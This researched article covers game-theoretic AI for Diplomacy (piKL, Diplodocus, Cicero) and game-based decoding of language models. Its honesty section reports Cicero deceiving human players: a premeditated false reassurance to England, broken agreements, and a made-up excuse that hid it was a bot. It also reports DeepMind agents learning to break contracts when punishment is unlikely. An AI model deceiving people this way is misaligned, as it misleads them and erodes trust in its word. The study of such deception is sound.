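DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, used nearly the same penalty, but its reference strategy moved during training so that the penalty faded. PiKL keeps its anchor fixed because staying close to human play is part of the aim, so it doesn't settle exactly on an equilibrium of the original game. Jacob and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, its average strategies come within a bounded distance of an equilibrium, and that the bound depends on λ. They also proved that after many rounds, the divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible payoff divided by λ.

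In no-press Diplomacy, a search with a λ of 0.1, the weight of its penalty for departing from human-like play, predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With a λ of 0.001, the agent predicted people better than a search with no penalty and scored about 5% more. This gain is unusual for a penalty and probably came from playing with agents that behaved like people. In chess and Go, a search guided by a human-trained network also predicted people's moves better than the network alone and won most games against it.

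Penalizing an agent for departing from human behavior makes it more predictable to the people around it. But people lie and betray one another in Diplomacy, so an agent that stays close to human behavior may learn to do the same. Cicero's designers therefore had to address honesty separately. Researchers later used the same penalty formula to choose among a language model's answers.

### Diplodocus

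Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the first full use of the method in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play, with piKL in place of regret matching. The anchor stayed the same throughout training, so the agent could improve while keeping to human conventions.

They also replaced the single λ with a range of values, because some people play much like the average and others calculate more. In each round of planning, every player draws a λ at random. During matches the values ran from 0.0001 to 0.1. Diplodocus itself played with the lowest, which gave it more freedom to choose the best reply. On the first turn it used higher values, which made its openings more varied and more human.

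Meta tested two versions, along with DORA and an agent called BRBot, which had trained to play the best response to the imitation network. Each bot played 50 games, each against six people, and 62 people took part. The organisers paid them by the hour, so that nobody had a reason to collude for prize money, and told them that every game included one AI agent but not which player it was.

| Player | Average score | Rank among 43 with five or more games |
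|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

*The rank uses a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents and for the country played.*

The method that had beaten the best specialists at the two-player game did slightly worse than an average player here. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is less certain because each average has a standard error of about four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. Three expert players also judged the bots' moves without knowing which bot made them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three named one as the bot they would most like to cooperate with.

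### Teaching a language model to mean something

Cicero had to talk with the other players while playing Diplomacy. To build it, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Of these, 40,408 included the players' messages, nearly 13 million in all. They took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict these messages from the conversation so far, the state of the board, recent moves and the rating of the player it was imitating.

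A model trained only in this way writes what a typical player might write, whether or not it fits a plan. The team therefore added another input, the intent, which is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model should write a message asking Italy for that support. The planner could then choose the orders, and the language model only had to write messages that matched them.

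To learn this connection, the model needed an intent for every message in the human games, and players hadn't recorded any. The simplest choice would be the orders that the two players went on to give. These are misleading if the sender was lying, or if later messages changed the plan. The team dealt with each problem in turn:

- It used an automatic lie detector to pick out turns on which players seemed to have told the truth about their orders, and trained a second model on those turns to predict orders from conversations.
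- It showed this second model only the conversation up to the message in question, as if the players had then stopped talking. It also added an invented exchange in which the two sides agreed, so that the model would predict the orders that a successful agreement would lead to.

On a small test set, the resulting intents matched the messages' content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The dialogue model then trained on the messages and their intents.

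Experts rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| Model's input | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Especially good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the state of the board did the most to stop it from mentioning impossible moves, while adding the intent helped most in keeping its messages consistent with the plan. Even with all of this information, about one message in eight didn't fit the board.

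### Planning a turn

Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan. Each plan began with predictions of what the other six players would do.

Conversations are private, and this complicates the predictions. If Cicero and Italy have agreed to attack Austria, Austria doesn't know. A program that used all its conversations to predict Austria's orders might expect it to defend against a plan it had never heard of. So Cicero planned for each pair of players separately:

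1. For each other player, Cicero looked at its conversation with that player, the board and recent moves. An imitation model used these to predict how the two of them would play, and the predictions became their anchor policies.
2. Cicero ran piKL for the pair, using a range of λ values as in Diplodocus. It assumed that the other five players would follow a policy from its self-play training.
3. Having predicted each player separately, Cicero allowed for the fact that the others were also talking to one another. It sampled 1,000 combinations of their orders and gave more weight to those that players tend to choose together.
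4. It chose the action that did best against these combinations, with a small bonus for actions that fitted its own conversations.

The bonus in step 4 was λ log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003. If the conversation made one action nine times as likely as another, their bonuses differed by 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007. A player's total score in a game runs from 0 to 1, so if the payoffs are on that scale, what Cicero had said could decide its choice between nearly equal moves but would rarely outweigh a larger difference in payoff. The team used a larger λ to predict the other players, so the conversations had more influence on those predictions.

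In one example, Cicero, playing France, is at war with England and offers to end the fighting. Its plan depends on England's reply. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the English Channel, and pulls back too. If England says it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that Cicero leaves two important provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because giving up both provinces would leave it too exposed.

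Cicero predicted what a message's sender would do by combining what people usually do after similar conversations with what the sender stood to gain, so it gave less weight to promises that went against the sender's interest. It had no separate test for whether a message was a lie.

The planner also relied on estimates of each position's value, which it learned through self-play. Simulating whole conversations in every practice game would have taken far too much computation. The team noticed that players' orders already reflect their talks, since people who have made a deal give orders that fit together. They therefore trained a single anchor on all seven players' orders jointly and kept the self-play close to it. This let Cicero learn from games in which players seemed to have negotiated, without generating any dialogue.

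### Choosing what to say

Meta described the rest of the process as forming an intent, writing several candidate messages and filtering them. The intent combined the action Cicero currently planned to play with the action that was best for Cicero among those the recipient was reasonably likely to take. Cicero's messages therefore tended to propose actions that the other player might plausibly want to take. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with, but critics have disputed that description.

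Telling people the real plan has an obvious cost, because the recipient may be the target. The model also produced nonsense, and sometimes ignored its intent. The team added filters for each of these problems:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for the kinds of mistakes that language models make. On a small set of examples, they caught 83% of nonsensical messages.
- A second filter rejected messages that made the planned orders less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent, and in doing so removed 24% of all messages in the test.
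- A third filter estimated how each message would change the other players' behavior and rejected those that lowered the value of Cicero's planned move. Experts preferred the messages it accepted 62% of the time.

The third filter made Cicero less likely to send a message that revealed an attack to its victim, because the warning would lower the value of the attack. Cicero could therefore keep a hostile plan secret without inventing a false one.

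Other filters dealt with insults, repetition and changes of subject.

### Forty games among people

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so a game took no more than two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked second of the 19 players who played five or more games, and in the top 10% of those who played more than once. It won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

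Meta told the public that Cicero had scored more than double the human average. This is true, but the human average was low partly because those players were competing against Cicero. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average of 25.8% left the other six with an average of 12.4% each. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get.

It is harder to tell how much Cicero's conversation contributed, because the trial didn't include a version that sent fewer or plainer messages. Diplodocus had averaged 27% against people, and SearchBot 26.6%, without sending any messages, but they played in different games against different opponents, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Cicero's. A silent player would probably struggle in a league where everyone else is talking. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later set out to separate strategy from communication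 in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, on the grounds that Cicero's strategy was already better than that of human players.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a machine. The website tells users that it has taken part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI agents, but Meta told the players in these games about Cicero only after the research had ended. No message sent during a game suggested that anyone had guessed, though one player said in a chat afterwards that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. By contrast, the team had told the players in the Diplodocus tournament that each game included a bot. A warning would have made it harder to know whether people cooperated with Cicero as they would with a person, but it would also have let them decide whether to cooperate with a program.

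Bakhtin and colleagues report that, despite the filters, Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans, got the board wrong or made poor strategic suggestions. They suspect that opponents overlooked these errors because time was short and people make similar ones. In slower games, players negotiate in more detail and have time to ask why an ally's message makes no sense. The intents also gave only crude control over conversation, because they could specify orders but not a decision to reveal information, ask a question or explain a move.

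Cicero's most important limit was that it considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it would affect relationships later in the game. Its estimate of a position's value ignored the conversations, so it valued the same board equally whether a neighbour trusted it or was furious at being betrayed. Cicero could respond to the neighbour's anger on the next turn, when their messages and moves changed its predictions, but it could not weigh that anger before deciding to betray them.

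## The dispute over Cicero's honesty, 2022–2026

Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to its partners, an unusual claim about a Diplomacy player because lying is common in the game. Meta's public web page *AI Gameplay* presents honesty as one of the program's tactics. According to *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts*, Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, suggested that it had become more honest over time, as strong human players do. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* called the program "almost entirely honest" and offered this as a clue to beating it. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, another expert player on the team, still describes Cicero's play as a strategic innovation and treats lying as a question of strategy.

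Critics went through the transcripts and found that Cicero had broken agreements and told at least one plain lie. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides defining honesty differently.

### What honesty meant in the design

Cicero wrote each message to fit the orders it planned to give on that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues say they chose this to make Cicero as honest as possible and to help it coordinate. But Cicero was free to change its plan, and it revised the plan after every message. It could truthfully tell England that its fleet would stay in port, get a better offer from Germany two minutes later, and attack England. No rule required it to write to England again, and the planner's small bonus for orders that matched its conversations would rarely have stopped the attack.

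The match between Cicero's messages and its plans also covered only the current turn. The intent behind a message included orders for later turns, but these came from a model that imitated people, not from Cicero's planner. A promise about next year therefore reflected what a human player in that position might intend. The intent could hold only definite orders, so it could not represent a conditional offer, such as defending an ally if somebody attacked.

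Cicero's messages probably matched its plans least closely when it was writing to a player it planned to attack. Its language model was trained on human messages, each labelled with the orders that the words seemed to imply. If a player promised support and then attacked, the label would normally be the promised support, so the model learned to write friendly messages when the plan was friendly. But people rarely announce an attack to its victim, so the training data contained few messages labelled with hostile plans. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their filter for messages that contradicted the plan missed about a third of them in a test.

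Cicero could also leave things out, since one of its filters rejected messages that would weaken its position, without checking whether they were true. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that she is about to play rock. When the choice of words seemed to matter, which the team expected about 15% of the time, Cicero wrote eight candidate messages and discarded the three that were worst for it.

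### The charge

Park, a researcher at MIT, made the case against Cicero with Goldstein and three other co-authors in a 2023 preprint, *AI Deception*. The journal *Patterns* published the final version in 2024. The paper defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. The test is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

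A player in Diplomacy can mislead an ally in several ways. One is a false statement, which is untrue when the player makes it. Another is a broken commitment, an agreement that the player doesn't carry out, whatever the reason. A player can also change plans without telling an ally, who keeps relying on a message that was true when it was sent. This usually leads to a broken commitment, even though the player hasn't lied.

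Park and colleagues describe four exchanges:

- Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any invasion there. When England believed the promise, Cicero let Germany know that the attack could go ahead.
- Playing France in the same game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England.
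- Playing Austria, it attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When another player asked where it had been, it said that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The North Sea exchange is the most serious. Park and colleagues call it premeditated because Cicero had already agreed on the attack with Germany when it reassured England, so a later change of plan can't explain the message. This is a strong argument that the message was false when Cicero sent it, but it doesn't establish that the planner chose the lie. The language model had access to all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with Germany, and was trained on messages from people who reassure their targets. It plausibly wrote what a human plotter would write, and the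 filters didn't block it. England was misled either way, and under Park and colleagues' definition the source of the lie matters less than whether such lies form a pattern.

The troop-free area and the attack on Russia look more like changes of plan. Cicero broke an agreement in both cases, but the exchanges don't show whether its promises matched its plans when it made them. Its explanation to Russia is also questionable, because the planner passed the language model orders without reasons, so the model had to supply a motive itself.

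The girlfriend message is plainly false, but it is weak evidence of strategy. Players often chat about their lives, and the language model had learned to do the same. To reduce this habit, the team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a human. This seems possible, though nobody designed or rewarded the lie for that purpose. People who play Diplomacy accept that a rival may lie about an attack, but these players hadn't agreed to be misled about whether the rival was a person. Meta had chosen not to tell them, partly because players in an earlier trial without messages said they had tried to identify the bot to attack it.

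Park and colleagues are less accurate about Cicero's training. They write that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of its data, but Meta used that subset to train the model that labelled messages with intents. The team built the subset by removing the 5% of turns it estimated were most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The model that wrote Cicero's messages was trained on the human conversations more broadly. Meta's precautions against lying were therefore weaker than "truthful" suggests, which makes the failures less surprising.

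In reply, Meta told the New York Post that its researchers had trained the models "solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to Prophecy Update (2024), a blog that collected press coverage. The blog added that a program trained for a game that allows lying has in effect been trained to lie. That is a fair objection to the idea that Cicero became dishonest by itself, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that Meta said it had made Cicero largely honest and then didn't report these exchanges. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Meta's article flagged none of them.

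### Counting lies in 24 games

Park and colleagues showed that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but they didn't measure how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues, a group led from the University of Maryland, came closer to measuring this. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. They paid people at least $70 for a game of about three hours and told them that at least one opponent was a computer.

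Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. They also guessed which opponents were machines. Cicero stored an intent for its messages, so its plans were recorded too. The researchers could therefore compare what each player planned, promised and did.

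Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. People became fairly good at telling which players were Cicero. Their average score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end.

People judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. These figures are better evidence of people's suspicions than of Cicero's honesty, because people were poor at detecting lies. Of the 162 messages from one another that they called lies, the senders had marked only five as false. Knowing that a message came from a machine, or losing to that machine, may have made them more suspicious.

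To measure broken promises directly, the researchers trained a program to turn English messages into Diplomacy orders. If a player agreed to move a fleet to Sweden and the final orders didn't include that move, the program recorded a broken commitment. To measure persuasion, it looked for cases where one player suggested a move that the other hadn't planned but then made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments per message | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
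|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to one another. But the detector's precision was 0.51, meaning only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed roughly three real cases in ten. The comparison rests on 53 flagged messages from Cicero and 35 between people, of which perhaps 27 and 18 were genuine. It is fair only if the detector makes similar mistakes with Cicero and with people, but human players often leave out details that the detector needs.

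The detector counts a changed plan as a broken commitment even if nobody meant to deceive. It also misses some lies, because it looks for promises of particular moves and checks only the previous message for context. In one game, a person playing Italy lied when accepting an alliance with Cicero's Turkey, and the detector couldn't register the lie because an alliance isn't a move. It would also miss a false promise to defend England if somebody attacked, or a made-up story about a girlfriend.

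The two accounts are largely compatible. Cicero's design tied its messages to the current turn's orders, and the detector can check only promises about those orders. The exchanges that Park and colleagues collected mostly concern alliances, future conduct or life outside the game, where the design gave little control over what Cicero said. Cicero could have been more reliable than people about its next move and still have told serious lies about other things. Neither paper gives an overall rate of false statements, so the claim that Cicero was "largely" honest has been neither proven nor refuted.

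Persuasion is easier to measure, with a precision of 0.81. Cicero and people both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with one another about twice as often as Cicero did with them. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and doesn't react much to what others say. Players' awareness that they were facing a machine may again explain part of the gap, since Meta's league opponents had no warning. Cicero's language model was far smaller than many later ones, so its weak persuasion is a poor guide to newer systems.

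The team also tested how much Cicero's messages helped it win against copies of itself. In each of 180 games, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. Depending on the game, the three talked normally, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of talk added about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. So at least against itself, Cicero won mainly through planning. But copies of one program share expectations about how to play and need conversation less than strangers do, so a silent Cicero might have fared worse among people.

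Human players lied to Cicero more often than to one another. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273), compared with about 2% of their messages to other people (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

DeepMind had studied agents that hold grudges in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues), published in December 2022, within weeks of Cicero's debut. The agents didn't use English. The researchers added formal contracts to DeepMind's earlier no-press agents, and each contract limits what two players may do on the next turn. Because a contract lists the permitted orders, nobody needs a detector to tell whether a player has broken it.

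They tested two kinds of contract. In one, two players promise not to attack each other. In the other, they agree on every order that both will give. An agent simulates what might happen under many possible contracts and with no deal. It then looks for the contract closest to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. If one contract would raise their chances of winning by 4 and 1 percentage points and another by 3 and 2, the agent prefers the second, because 3 × 2 is more than 4 × 1.

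When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. The researchers then made the contracts non-binding. A "conditional deviator" signs a contract, assumes its partner will comply, and picks the move that is best for itself. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused all further deals with anyone who had broken a contract. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game trying to make the offender lose. Normally an agent chooses the move that gives it the best estimated chance of winning, Vᵢ. After player j breaks a contract, a sanctioning agent maximises

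Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vⱼ is the offender's chance of winning and α, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on punishment. Suppose Bob has betrayed Alice. One move would give Alice a 20% chance and leave Bob with 25%, and another would give her 18% and Bob 15%. She would ordinarily choose the first. Now the first scores −5 and the second scores 3, so she gives up two points of her own chances to take ten from Bob.

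When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. The researchers then let a deviator learn when to break its word while playing against six sanctioning agents. It waited for a turn when it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents.

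But that small share of broken contracts was well timed. In games where the agent broke one, it did so around turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of them. Nash's player who cooperates until the other defects can sustain cooperation only if the two are likely to meet again, and near the end of a Diplomacy game little time remains for punishment. The agent was honest because lying usually hurt it more than it helped, and it stopped being honest when that changed. An average rate of kept promises hides this, and a few broken promises can decide a game, which is another reason for caution about Cicero's 0.76%.

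Punishing others also puts an agent at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that an agent might do better by no longer punishing others, or by breaking contracts itself, so a group of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or systems that track reputation, might keep agents honest for longer. It is unclear whether the result carries over to negotiation in ordinary language, because the agents could use only simple two-player contracts and the researchers held the underlying strategies fixed.

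### Language models without special training

Cicero needed tens of thousands of human conversations and a separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested general language models without either. They built a program that describes the board to a model in text and runs the game. Earlier attempts had relied on the most advanced models or on extra training, because the state of a Diplomacy game is hard to describe compactly. The researchers revised the description until a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish full games with messages.

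Larger models did best, though smaller ones still played adequately. The team also studied persuasion and aggressive styles of play. The study ranked the models against one another, so it doesn't show how any of them would do against Cicero or a strong human player. But playing the full game no longer takes a specially built system, and other researchers can now repeat such experiments cheaply.

Researchers have also begun to study how players negotiate, as well as who wins. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify the tactics in players' messages, and compares models with people. It cites evidence that changing the prompt can turn a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one without retraining. If so, a model's honesty in one Diplomacy experiment may depend heavily on the instructions it received. *Should I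 Trust You?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to detect deception in negotiations, which would help the player being deceived.

The question that divided Meta and its critics is harder to settle for general language models. Researchers could compare Cicero's messages with its record of planned orders, but a general model has no separate planner to check. Researchers can ask it to write down its plan, but Park and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave reasons that weren't the real basis of their answers. A transcript can show that a model broke a promise, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model planned to break it when making it.

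## Decoding language models as a game, from 2023

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into an answer. The simplest procedure picks the most probable word each time. In 2023 researchers began to treat decoding as a game, using methods that earlier teams had built for poker and Diplomacy. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied the penalty formula from Meta's Diplomacy agents to question answering. The group worked at MIT and the MIT-IBM AI Lab rather than at a company with a game theory team, but two members, Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina, had been on the Cicero team.

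### Two answers from one model

There are two ways to get a language model to choose from a list of possible answers. One is to ask the question and rank the answers by the probability the model assigns to each. The other is to show the model the question with one answer at a time and ask whether that answer is correct. If the model represented the facts consistently, both methods would pick the same answer.

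Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, measured how often the two methods disagree. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The methods disagreed on 46% to 69% of questions, with an average of 59.7%.

When a model generates an answer, it may spread probability over several contradictory answers. When it judges an answer, its confidence may not match how often it is right, or may depend on small details of wording. Multiplying the two probabilities is an easy compromise, but they come from different prompts and may not be on comparable scales. Asking the model to reconsider in writing can work better, but it takes much more computation.

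### The consensus game

Jacob and colleagues turn the two methods into two players, a generator and a discriminator, who have to understand each other. A round has three steps:

1. A fair coin sets a hidden value, "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator sees the value and sends one answer from the list. If the value is "correct", it should send a correct answer, and otherwise a wrong one.
3. The discriminator sees the answer but not the value, and guesses the value.

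Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so their interests are identical. If v is the hidden value and y the answer, each player's expected payoff is

½ Σ π_G(y | v) × π_D(v | y),

where the sum runs over both values and all the answers. Here π_G(y | v) is the probability that the generator sends y when the value is v, and π_D(v | y) is the probability that the discriminator guesses v on seeing y.

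If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players do perfectly when the generator says "Honolulu" for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the answers that way. They do equally well if both reverse the code, so that "Nairobi" means "correct" and "Honolulu" means "incorrect". Both codes are equilibria. Other equilibria communicate nothing. If the generator gives the same answer for "correct" and "incorrect", and the discriminator always guesses "correct", each gets one half on average and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

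Self-play had the same problem in Diplomacy. Jacob and colleagues use the same remedy as piKL, the planning method behind Cicero, and penalize each player by λ × D(π ‖ π¹) for moving away from an anchor policy, π¹. In Diplomacy the anchor was a network that imitated people, but here it is the player's initial policy, which comes from the language model's probabilities. The players therefore look for a shared code that stays close to those probabilities.

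### Equilibrium ranking, step by step

Equilibrium ranking is the procedure that computes this code. It first builds the two initial policies. Suppose the model gives these probabilities when asked for a correct answer, and then for an incorrect one:

| Answer | Asked for a correct answer | Asked for an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chicago | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Nairobi | 0.28 | 0.42 |

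Plain ranking would choose Chicago. The initial generator divides each number in the first column by the sum of its row, which discounts answers the model tends to produce whatever it is asked. This gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which become 33%, 40% and 27% when scaled to add up to 1, so Chicago is still ahead.

Now suppose that the model, acting as a judge, gives Honolulu a 0.9 chance of being correct, and Chicago and Nairobi 0.3 each. The initial discriminator makes a similar adjustment to cancel out any tendency of the model to call every answer correct, but here it leaves the numbers unchanged.

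The players then update their policies over many rounds. After round t, the generator's new policy is

π_G(y | v) ∝ exp[(Q(y | v) + λ log π¹_G(y | v)) / (1/(ηt) + λ)].

Q(y | v) is the discriminator's average probability, over all rounds so far, of guessing v when it sees y, halved because each value of v comes up half the time. The learning rate η controls how quickly the players start to respond to each other. Jacob and colleagues set both η and λ to 0.1, so the divisor is 10.1 after the first round and the new policy is almost flat, giving each answer a probability of about a third. By round 5,000 the divisor has fallen to 0.102, and the formula is nearly the one from Diplomacy, the initial probability multiplied by exp(Q/λ).

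If the discriminator's averages are still 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 at one such late update, then Q for Honolulu is 0.45, and exp(0.45/0.1) is about 90.

| Answer | Initial generator | exp(Q/λ) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 0.333 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 91% |
| Chicago | 0.400 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 5% |
| Nairobi | 0.267 | 4.48 | 1.20 | 4% |

The discriminator's strong preference has outweighed the generator's mild one. The discriminator updates by the same formula, using how often the generator sends each answer for "correct" and for "incorrect". After repeating the late update until the numbers stop changing, the generator gives Honolulu a probability of 98% and the discriminator is close to certain of it. The same calculation also ends at Honolulu if the players start from the reverse code, in which "Nairobi" means "correct". With these numbers, the penalty is strong enough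 to remove the perverse equilibrium.

At the end, the procedure ranks the answers by either player's final policy. It doesn't retrain the model and queries it only once, at the start. Jacob and colleagues report about 40 microseconds a round, so 5,000 rounds take about a fifth of a second. In the conference version of the paper, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2024) said they had no formal guarantee of convergence, though the players converged well in practice.

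### Scores in 2023

The tests used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The multiple-choice sets included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science, in an easy and a hard version), RACE (English reading comprehension exams for middle and high school) and HHH (200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless replies). The table compares equilibrium ranking, as scored by the discriminator, with plain ranking and with each initial policy on its own.

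| Task and model size | Plain ranking | Initial generator | Initial discriminator | Equilibrium ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7 billion | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13 billion | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, 7 billion | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13 billion | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High, 7 billion | 46.4 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High, 13 billion | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
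| HHH, 7 billion | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| HHH, 13 billion | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly.*

The gains over plain ranking were as large as 15 points, but much of the improvement came from the adjustment that produces the initial policies, before any game takes place. On ARC-Challenge with the smaller model, the adjustment alone raised the generator's score from 47.3% to 56.5%, and the game added 1.8 points. Across all 12 combinations of task and model size, the game beat the better of its two initial policies by 1.4 to 3.9 points in ten and did worse in two. The larger loss was on HHH, where the 13-billion-parameter model fell eight points short of the discriminator it started from. Using different penalties for the two players raised its score to 70.6%, but Jacob and colleagues used one setting everywhere else.

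The game does seem to protect against choosing the wrong method. The judge was ten points better than plain ranking on MMLU with the smaller model and nearly five points worse on ARC-Challenge, and nobody would know beforehand which would do better. Equilibrium ranking was close to or above the better of the two in nearly every case.

With equilibrium ranking, the 7-billion model drew attention by outscoring much larger ones. It scored 58.3% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 56.0% for LLaMA with 65 billion parameters and 53.0% for Google's PaLM with 540 billion. On RACE-High it scored 56.4%, compared with 51.6% and 49.1%. The larger models used ordinary decoding, though, and a better procedure might have helped them as well. In the 2024 version of the paper, the 65-billion model reached 59.7% on ARC-Challenge with contrastive decoding, which favours answers to which a strong model assigns much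 higher probability than a weak one does. That was above the 7-billion model with equilibrium ranking and below the 13-billion one. There is also some doubt about the baseline. LLaMA's developers had reported 72.8% for plain ranking with the 7-billion model on ARC-Easy, while Jacob and colleagues got 68.2% from their own implementation and 71.5% with the game.

The gains were much smaller when the model had to write its own answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers sampled 20 solutions per problem. Taking the most common answer solved 14.7% of the problems with the smaller model and 22.5% with the larger one. Equilibrium ranking solved 15.1% and 23.0%, gains of about one standard deviation.

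### Bayesian games and peer review

Zhang and colleagues kept the consensus game's two players but changed the payoff. In their Bayesian decoding game, the players succeed when they rank the answers in the same order, with a penalty for the largest remaining gap between their probabilities. The researchers prove that the game has n! equilibria for n answers, one for each possible order, so a question with four options has 24. As in the consensus game, reaching a sensible equilibrium depends on the initial policies. Each player responds to the other's latest policy rather than to an average over all rounds, and the process stops once the orders match and the gap is small. In one example this took about 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the consensus game.

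On the same LLaMA models, the new game averaged 60.1%, compared with 59.0% for the consensus game and 50.6% for plain ranking. With the larger model, it scored lower than the consensus game on RACE-High, 60.3% to 62.8%. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS as *From Self-Check to Consensus*, and its main comparison was still between the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and PaLM.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on three newer models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, each with about 7 billion parameters. One was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Each method chose one answer with each model, and a majority vote across the three models decided the final answer.

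| Task | Plain ranking | Equilibrium ranking | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.19 | 88.57 | 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.01 | 77.52 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 59.98 | 59.66 | 70.73 |
| GPQA | 18.08 | 16.52 | 22.54 |

Equilibrium ranking made almost no difference here. The evidence isn't strong, because Chen and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have got the best out of this one. Their set-up also seems to have lowered every method's scores on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, every method in the table scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing. Still, the result fits the idea that the game helps most when a model's two views conflict badly, as LLaMA's did.

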